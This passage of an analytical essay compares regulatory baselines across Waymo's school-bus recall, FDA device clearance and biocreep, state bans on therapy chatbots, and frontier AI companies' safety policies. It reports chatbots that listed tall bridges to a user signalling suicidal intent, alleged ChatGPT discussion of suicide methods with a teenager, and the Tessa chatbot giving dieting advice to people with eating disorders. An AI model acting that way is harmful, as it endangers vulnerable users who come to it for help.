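A 2025 recall of Waymo's cars tests these replies. In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes what went wrong.

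Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly classified the cars as blocking it. All 3,067 cars had the fault. The first known case was on September 22, and Waymo corrected the software across the fleet between November 5 and 17. None of the cars hit anyone, though Waymo knew of 12 citations.

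The reply about shared repairs holds up fairly well to this point, since Waymo corrected its fleet eight weeks after the first known case. But the violations continued, and by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

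At least one later violation had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal crash investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. Waymo's cars share remote staff as well as software, so a software fix doesn't correct every fault they have in common.

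Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they did not affect Waymo's injury record. A regulator who looked only at injuries would have had no reason to act until a car hit a child. Regulators therefore also need to count traffic violations and near misses, as RoSPA recommends. The UN's ban on unreasonable risk gives them grounds to act on such a fault even when the fleet as a whole is much safer than human drivers.

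Waymo has since issued recalls for other faults, covering 3,791 cars that could drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026) and, in a second notice, 3,871 that could enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo's published injury comparison excludes freeways.

### Should the cars stop during school hours?

In a letter dated November 20, 2025, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law" (Austin ISD, 2025). The demand would have kept the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, no matter how few crashes they had.

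The district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not have had the new software yet. In one case, a car drove past a stopped bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district said it couldn't let Waymo go on endangering students while the company worked on a fix. It repeated the demand in January.

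No human driver could give the guarantee the district asked for, and stopping the service would also do harm. In Austin, Waymo has had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. Each million miles driven by average drivers instead would add about 2.7 injury crashes, and some of those drivers would pass stopped school buses too. But children who cross in front of the buses would bear the risk from this fault, while most of the benefit of keeping the service would go to other people.

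Waymo answered with a relative claim, saying it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, as reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Checking this requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers come upon a stopped school bus, and how often each passes it illegally. If human drivers illegally passed 1 in every 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo's cars would have to meet about 3,000 without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that they did better. Such evidence is far easier to collect than evidence about deaths. Waymo also says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. But the number of citations depends on who is watching for violations, and it doesn't show how many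 buses the cars met.

A narrower rule could protect the children with fewer drawbacks. A regulator could keep the cars off bus routes at the times when children get on and off, or require the cars to wait until the stop arm folds in, even if a remote worker tells them to go. It could lift the restriction once the cars had encountered enough stopped buses without a violation, and reimpose it if a later update brought the fault back.

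## Medical AI: fixed accuracy targets and comparison with earlier devices

Britain decided against a numerical target for driverless cars partly because crashes are too rare for trials to measure. Medical software is often easier to test, because a few hundred patients are enough to estimate how often it misses a common disease. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, has held some AI devices to numerical targets, but it clears most AI devices for sale by comparing each with an earlier device.

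### The target for IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year, though early treatment works well. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for the disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor checking the images. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency had allowed to make a diagnosis on its own.

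*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care offices. Office staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded the experts' pictures, and the researchers treated their majority vote as the correct grade.

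The company, IDx, had discussed the targets with the FDA beforehand. *Sensitivity*, the medical name for recall, is the share of sick people the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people it clears.

| | Target | Level the trial had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

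The software flagged 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy. It also flagged 65 of the 621 people who didn't. It did better on disease that threatened sight, flagging 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed it.

The statistical test was easier to pass than the targets suggest. IDx had to show that the true sensitivity was above 75 percent, allowing for chance, which the trial did comfortably. The trial didn't show that the true figure is above 85 percent, because the confidence interval goes down to about 82. The target also applied to all patients together, unlike the floors for each group in cancer screening. The researchers found no significant difference in sensitivity by sex, race or ethnicity, but with 198 cases they could have missed a moderate difference.

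A fixed target also means little until the regulator specifies the test. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images, about 10 points higher than in real clinics. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes another study, in which specialists graded the same patients by two scales. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91 percent by one scale and 68 percent by the other, so whether it met an 85 percent target would have depended on which scale the regulator chose.

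### Patients who would otherwise go unexamined

Eye doctors might not meet the target either. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies that measured doctors' examinations against the same grading standard and found average sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 percent. Those studies involved different patients, so their results aren't directly comparable with the trial's. Abràmoff founded IDx, which paid for the trial, although an outside firm prevented the company from accessing the software or the results until the trial ended. Eye doctors also look for other diseases. IDx-DR did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma, which it was not designed to detect.

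Many patients, though, would otherwise get no examination. About half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, as an FDA official noted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes, 200 of whom have retinopathy that needs attention. If half of the patients see an eye doctor who catches 73 percent of cases, the doctor finds 73 cases. If IDx-DR checks everyone during a routine visit, it flags about 174 of the 200, along with about 74 people who don't have the disease. But a flag helps only if the patient then goes to an eye doctor. Using the software leads to more diagnosed cases if more than about 42 percent of flagged patients go, assuming the doctor then recognizes the disease.

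A randomized trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins published in 2024 suggests this is achievable. They offered one group of people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, the AI examination on the spot and referred the other group to an eye doctor. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had been examined, compared with 22 percent of the 83 in the other group. The software gave 25 people an abnormal result, and 16 of them, or 64 percent, then saw an eye doctor. At that rate, about 111 of the clinic's 174 flagged patients would see one.

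The gain in screening is large partly because patients didn't have to make another appointment, so convenience may explain as much of it as AI does. A camera in the same office that sent its pictures to a human reader might increase screening nearly as much. Adults in ordinary primary care may also behave differently from young patients at a specialist center. The trial measured whether patients were examined, but not the effect on their sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most of the evidence for this kind of AI concerns accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

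IDx-DR met its accuracy target, so the target did not keep it off the market. A hypothetical rival that caught only 70 percent of cases would fail, even though it would help people who never see an eye doctor. It would leave patients slightly worse off if it replaced a yearly visit to a doctor who catches 73 percent. The FDA could keep most of the benefit by authorizing the product only for patients who have missed their examinations. The remaining danger is that a false all-clear persuades someone with early symptoms to stay away from the doctor.

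### How 510(k) clearance works

IDx-DR had no predecessor, so it went through a route called De Novo, which the FDA uses for new kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk. Most devices take a faster route, named after section 510(k) of the federal law on food, drugs and devices. It has four steps:

1. The maker picks a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market, to serve as the baseline.
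2. The maker shows that the new device has the same intended use.
3. If the technology differs, the maker shows that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.
4. If the FDA agrees, it declares the two devices "substantially equivalent" and the maker can start selling. Other makers can then use the new device as a predicate.

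The predicate also determines a device's class and which special requirements apply, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*. Evidence for equivalence can come from patients, but laboratory tests are enough for many devices.

When Congress set up this system in 1976, it let devices already on sale serve as predicates, even if nobody had tested them properly. The Delaney Clause also left old products on the market, but it shut out safer new ones. Under the device system, a new device can reach the market by being about as good as an old one, no matter how good the old one is.

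### What went wrong with metal-on-metal hips

The best-known failure of this system is the ASR hip implant, made by Johnson & Johnson's DePuy. Its metal ball moved inside a metal cup, and the two could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. The FDA cleared the version sold in the United States as substantially equivalent to earlier hips, without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled the ASR in August 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. In British records, about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

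In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's chain of predicates in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. Some of the oldest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. A maker could legally cite a device as a predicate despite its poor medical record.

Each comparison could be reasonable and the chain of comparisons could still lead to an unsafe device. A new hip might have a cup similar to one earlier device's and a ball similar to another's, but neither earlier device shows how the new cup and ball wear against each other inside a patient. In 2016 the FDA began requiring metal-on-metal total hips to go through its strictest review, in which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

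### Predicate chains among AI devices

The FDA had cleared or authorized more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 that the agency authorized in 2024. Of these, 159 went through 510(k) and 9 through De Novo. The typical review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 for De Novo, which gives manufacturers a clear reason to look for a predicate.

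The researchers could identify the main predicate for 155 of the 159 devices. Some devices shared one, so there were 141 different predicates:

- 50 were not on the FDA's list of AI devices.
- 137 had themselves gone through 510(k), so their own clearance also rested on an earlier device.
- Only 4 had come through De Novo, as IDx-DR did.

An older program without AI can be a reasonable predicate for AI software that does the same job, such as measuring the size of an organ. The comparison is less helpful when the AI can fail in ways the older program couldn't, for example by doing badly on scans from a hospital whose equipment wasn't represented in its training data.

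Long chains would matter less if each new device came with good evidence of its own, but the public summaries provide little. Only 49 of the 168 gave both sensitivity and specificity, though some devices don't diagnose anything, so those measures wouldn't suit them. Only 26 gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found six with a randomized trial.

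*Digital Mental Health*, a review of psychiatric software, describes a device that was cleared by comparison with an earlier one. In 2020 the FDA authorized EndeavorRx, a video game that treats attention problems, for ages 8 to 12, based on evidence from children. In 2025 it cleared Prismira, another company's product for adults aged 22 to 55, with EndeavorRx as the predicate. Evidence about adults therefore had to come from somewhere other than the 2020 decision, such as a new trial, which a maker can include in a 510(k) application.

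### How five approvals can double the number of missed cases

Suppose a regulator accepts any device whose sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below its predicate's. The first device finds 90 percent of cases. If each new device is 2 points less sensitive than its predicate and then becomes the next predicate, sensitivity falls to 88, 86, 84, 82 and 80 percent, and all five new devices pass. The last device misses 200 of every 1,000 people with the disease, compared with 100 for the first.

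In general, if the first device has sensitivity *s* and the allowance is *m*, sensitivity after *n* approvals can be as low as

*s* − *nm*.

This is the worst case, and many new devices are better than their predicates. But a maker can choose its predicate, so the effective standard is the weakest suitable device on the market, not the average one. Even if most products improve, a maker can still get a device cleared that is slightly worse than a poor one already on sale.

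A small decline is also hard to detect. To show that a new device is no more than 2 percentage points worse than one with 90 percent sensitivity, a trial with separate patients for each would need about 3,500 people with the disease per device, and an equally good device would still fail one time in five. IDx-DR's trial had 198 people with the disease. Testing both devices on the same people requires fewer, but a regulator that relies on small studies may not notice a 2-point loss. It is also unlikely to find out later because, as *AEGIS* explains, no one has to report a gradual loss of performance to the FDA.

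### Biocreep and the fixed reference treatment

Drug researchers call baseline drift *biocreep*. It arises in *non-inferiority trials*, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Researchers run them when the new treatment has another advantage, such as fewer side effects, or when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Before the trial, they set a *non-inferiority margin*, which is how much worse the new treatment may be. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes the cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial.

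Regulators try to limit the loss in each trial. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that a new drug typically has to keep at least half of the standard drug's effect, and that the loss must also be small enough for doctors to accept. The narrower of the two margins applies. But losing up to half of the effect each time can remove most of the benefit if each new drug becomes the standard for the next. Suppose a heart drug prevents 40 deaths per 1,000 patients compared with a placebo. A successor that keeps half of the effect prevents 20, the next 10, and the one after that 5.

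Careless trials make this worse, because when patients in a non-inferiority trial stop taking their assigned drug or switch to the other one, the two groups' results become more alike and the new drug looks as good as the old one. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of participants switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. In an ordinary trial, which has to show that a new drug is better, the same carelessness would make the company less likely to succeed. *Through the looking glass* notes that European regulators therefore recommend adding a placebo group where possible, though this is often unethical when a proven treatment exists.

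The usual solution is to keep the reference fixed. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin on trials that compared the original drug with a placebo. In the heart example, every successor would then have to prevent at least 20 deaths per 1,000, no matter how many drugs came between it and the original. For the devices, an allowance of 2 points below the original 90 percent would accept the one with 88 percent and reject the one with 86.

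IDx-DR's later history shows how a 510(k) chain can have this kind of anchor. In 2022 the FDA cleared version 2.3 by comparing it with version 2.0, according to Innolitics' copy of the agency's file, *K213037 · Digital Diagnostics, Inc.* (2022). Version 2.0 had also gone through 510(k), and its file on Innolitics has no new accuracy figures, only the maker's statement that the changes did not affect clinical performance. But for version 2.3 the maker went back to the data from the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7 percent and specificity 90.1 percent, almost the same as in 2018.

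Reusing the same patients makes a decline easy to spot, but a developer who has seen the test images can tune the software to them. The score may then stay high while performance in clinics gets worse. Someone other than the developer should keep the images, as an outside firm did during the original trial.

The FDA can also combine the two approaches. In 2022 it cleared a rival eye-screening system, AEYE-DS, through 510(k), but the test still had fixed criteria: sensitivity above 82 percent and specificity above 87 percent, according to Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc.* (2022). AEYE-DS reached 93 and 91 percent. A chain of such devices can't drift below the floor, however many links it has. (Companies that compare each frontier AI model with the last one face the same danger of drift.)

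A fixed reference can become outdated, though. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* stresses that comparing a treatment with a reference is only worthwhile if strong evidence supports the reference. AI therapy is too new to have such a reference.

### AI therapy where therapists are scarce

By November 2026, seven US states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Under the Illinois law of 2025, licensed therapists can use AI for tasks such as scheduling, but AI can't conduct therapy or make treatment decisions by itself. The law is stricter than the accuracy target for IDx-DR, because a chatbot can't qualify to provide therapy however well it performs.

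California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, by 40–0 in the senate and 74–1 in the assembly (LegiScan, *CA SB903*), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom thought the restrictions too broad, partly because they would have required a professional to approve even routine screening results. He did sign another bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently doing work that the law reserves for licensed clinicians.

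Supporters of SB 903, including the head of the state's association of family therapists in a press release from Senator Padilla's office, argued that a chatbot can miss emotional cues, make psychosis worse, or agree with a patient who needs to be challenged. But the bill would not have increased the number of therapists, and Reed Smith's *California lawmakers target AI mental health services with new bill* notes that much of the state's population lives in areas with too few mental health providers, which is one reason people use AI for therapy.

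The best evidence for the chatbots comes from a randomized trial of 210 adults, published in 2025 by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues. It tested Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot developed by researchers at Dartmouth College. Among participants who used Therabot for four weeks, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent in those with depression and 31 percent in those with anxiety. Both groups improved significantly more than similar people on a waiting list.

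A waiting list is the right baseline for someone who can't get a therapist, but comparing Therabot with a waiting list doesn't show whether it is as good as a therapist. Staff also watched the conversations and could step in, a safeguard that a commercial app might not offer. And the trial was far too small to rule out rare but serious harm. About 100 people used Therabot during the main test, so even if none of them had come to serious harm, that would only rule out a rate above about 3 percent.

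Evidence of harm comes mostly from other products. In 2025 researchers led by Jared Moore at Stanford University sent several chatbots messages that suggested delusions or suicidal thoughts. When they mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, some of the chatbots listed them. Companies have since replaced those models, so the failure rates are out of date, but the study still shows what a safety test should include. That August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. A law that covers only services offered as therapy might not apply to ChatGPT, which is a general chatbot.

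An earlier case illustrates both sides of the dispute. Researchers tested Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, in a randomized trial of 700 women. Those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The version they tested gave only answers that people had written in advance. The company that ran Tessa later added generative AI, so the trial, though sound, had tested a different version from the one in use. In 2023 users reported that Tessa was giving them dieting advice, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders, and the National Eating Disorders Association took it down. The association was closing its telephone helpline, staffed by people, at about the same time, so people seeking help lost both services.

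Tessa is a good reason to retest a chatbot after every major change, but a weak reason to ban all chatbots. A state could license a chatbot if people who used it in a trial did better than people on a waiting list, and if it met a fixed standard for recognizing emergencies and passing them to a person. The license could cover people who are waiting for a therapist or can't afford one, and exclude people with psychosis until someone had tested the chatbot on them. Such a license would be harder to enforce than a ban, and a health insurer might still use the chatbot as a reason to pay for fewer therapists. The state would have to watch for this, because it would leave patients who now have a therapist worse off.

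A ban on chatbots designed for therapy doesn't stop people from typing their problems into a general chatbot. Ibarra (2026), in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, reports that more people are turning to chatbots for mental health advice. After a ban, some users of the therapy products will wait for a human therapist, some will go without help, and some will switch to a chatbot that nobody has tested as a treatment. The case for a ban depends heavily on how many do each, which a state could find out by surveying former users.

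## Frontier AI models: from fixed risk limits to comparison with competitors

General chatbots run on *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time. The companies that build them have mostly written their own rules for the most serious risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that sabotages its developer's work. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first such policy in September 2023 and promised to keep risk at an acceptable level. Since February 2026, many of its promises have depended on what its competitors do.

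### A promise about absolute risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". This is an absolute threshold, though it depends on a judgment of what is acceptable rather than on a number.

The policy matched dangerous capabilities with safeguards. For example, before releasing a model that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic had to have protections in place, such as filters on the model's answers and defenses against theft of the model.

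From October 2024, Anthropic also had to make a positive case that each new model fell well short of the next danger level. This put the burden of proof on the developer, as the FDA does with new food additives. The case became harder to make as the models improved. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level for automating AI research. But it conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

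A footnote in the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already made an exception to the old promise. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger level without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3 made this reasoning central to the policy.

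### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back, but one developer may achieve nothing by holding back alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on all developers together. If one stops to build safeguards and the rest carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research, so its pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

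The policy now has two lists of safeguards for each dangerous capability. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, a list Anthropic "cannot commit to following" by itself.

For some dangers the two lists are nearly the same. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry standard for weapons that people already know how to make. The lists differ most for AI that can automate research or dramatically speed it up. The industry standard calls for a strong argument that a model won't significantly help anyone, including a team backed by a leading state or the developer's own chief executive, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test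 its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings with an outside review. The old policy required a result, but a company could take all these worthwhile measures and still leave the risk too high.

Anthropic also set rules for arguing from marginal risk. It must report the absolute risk of its models even when they add little to the risk competitors' models already pose. If it considers the industry's total risk high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit how much risk the argument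 can justify.

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and is still the newest listed on Anthropic's policy page, which was last updated on December 2.

### Three scenarios involving competitors

An appendix commits Anthropic to stricter conduct in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, for as long as it has a significant lead |
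| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

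The first promise restores something like an absolute threshold in the one case where a pause can't simply hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But the promise ends if the company loses its lead, so a long enough delay would end the duty to delay. The second sets a relative standard, with competitors as the baseline, and doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. The third can only strengthen safeguards. Like the search for a less discriminatory lending model, it is based on what a company could readily do better.

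None of these scenarios covers the situation that originally worried Anthropic, in which competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards. In that situation, the policy requires a risk report and, where marginal risk matters to the decision, approval from the board and the trust. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

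This gap became more important in November 2026. A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which can be met in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for the pace of AI progress to double, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold each year, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, and it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

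In August, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR estimated the acceleration at 1.97 times, using the unredacted report's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

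Then, on November 10, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", as Zinner also reports. Acting on a forecast makes sense, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. But the first scenario also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Without that evidence, the appendix does not require Anthropic to slow down, even if it meets its own threshold.

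In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, values the openness of the new risk reports and safety roadmaps but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything to compensate. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

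That preference is reasonable if the company would have broken the old promise. But a company may keep a promise because breaking it would do damage, and it gives up that pressure on itself when it honestly announces that it may not hold back. Regulators create similar pressure by threatening to refuse approval, but Anthropic, in effect its own regulator, announced that it might not refuse.

### OpenAI's clause and the European code

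The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows a similar adjustment. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with a dangerous capability and no comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that capability. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

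The last condition is weaker than it looks, because it only requires OpenAI to do better than the careless developer. If that developer's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95 percent, OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 60 percent and still be "more protective". Only the first condition could prevent this, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of its marginal risk.

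Meta's 2025 framework used a broader baseline. Its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so help that an attacker could get from any existing tool didn't count.

The European Union uses comparison for a different purpose. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer can classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk. To do so, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm. The new model must also score no higher on the relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. A model that qualifies can skip the independent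 outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires. (European rail regulation similarly lets builders argue from a comparable system already in service.)

The reference model must have been through the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code came out, and in either case there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exemption for older models resembles the US device law of 1976, which let untested products serve as predicates. But a model that was itself accepted by comparison hasn't had the full assessment, so it shouldn't be able to serve as the reference for the next one. That protects against the drift that can occur when each medical device is compared with the one before it.

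The developer also needs to know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards. The code presumes this only for models whose details the developer has, so the baseline will usually be one of the developer's own earlier models. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which can reduce safeguards because a competitor has already raised the risk, the European provision reduces testing because the risk hasn't risen.

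### How marginal risk can mislead

A company that argues from marginal risk needs to know how dangerous its competitors' models are, but usually doesn't. It can test a public model by sending it requests, but it can't see the model's internal safeguards, unreleased successors or security against theft. Even invited inspectors can publish only part of what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions prevent competitors from checking claims on which their own promises may depend.

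The comparison can also leave out how much people use a model. If a new chatbot is cheaper and brings in millions of new users, the total number of dangerous answers goes up even if the chatbot is no more likely than its competitor to give dangerous advice in any one conversation.

Baseline drift is a danger here too, as Williams and colleagues and, separately, Alaga and Chen have warned. Two companies can even take turns being each other's baseline. Fixing the baseline at a particular date prevents this. Anthropic does so in its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which depends on whether a model could replace experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Later releases can't make a dangerous model look ordinary under that test, though they still could in Anthropic's comparison with competitors.

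A fixed baseline doesn't solve the problem of many small contributions. Suppose ten companies each run a model with an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent.

Each company can truthfully claim that it adds only about half a percentage point. Suppose instead that an attacker needs just one capable model and could use any of the ten. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each company's marginal risk is zero even though the ten companies together created the entire danger.

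Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a well-known version of this puzzle, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that makes the victims' pain imperceptibly worse, and together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. This suggests that each AI company should answer for a share of the total harm, as factories on a polluted river do, even when the river would be no cleaner without any one of them.

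### When one company's restraint doesn't help

The argument for comparing with competitors is that one company's restraint can leave total harm unchanged or may even increase it. Suppose a careful company's model handles 10 million tasks a year and causes 2 serious harms per million, while its competitors' models handle 20 million tasks and cause 5 per million. Together they cause 20 + 100 = 120 serious harms a year.

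If the careful company withdraws its model and all its customers switch to competitors, who then handle 30 million tasks, the total rises to 150. If only 20 percent of the work moves and nobody does the rest, the total falls to 110. If 40 percent moves, the total stays the same. Whether the company should stay in the market therefore depends on what its customers would do, just as whether to ban therapy chatbots depends on how many users would turn to an untested alternative.

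This is a good reason not to judge a company only by its absolute risk, but the calculation assumes that its competitors won't react to what it does. Racing to stay ahead can make them speed up, and slowing down might let them slow down too.

The two sides of this dispute agree more than one might expect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends what Anthropic's chief executive calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that safe practices are possible and others copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is believable. Amodei also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

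Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. If Anthropic's best safety practice is still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, then getting competitors to copy it isn't worth the added speed. Mowshowitz also notes a second concession by Amodei, that a company can still influence others from second place, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for staying in front, because a company that could do most of its good from slightly behind has less reason to worry that any pause will help its competitors.

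Anthropic has since shown some unilateral restraint. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

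One day's share price is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any restraint. It doesn't show whether the delay made anyone safer, which depends on what other developers did in the meantime. The six-week delay was also much shorter than the open-ended pause the old policy could have required. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### Better aligned and more dangerous

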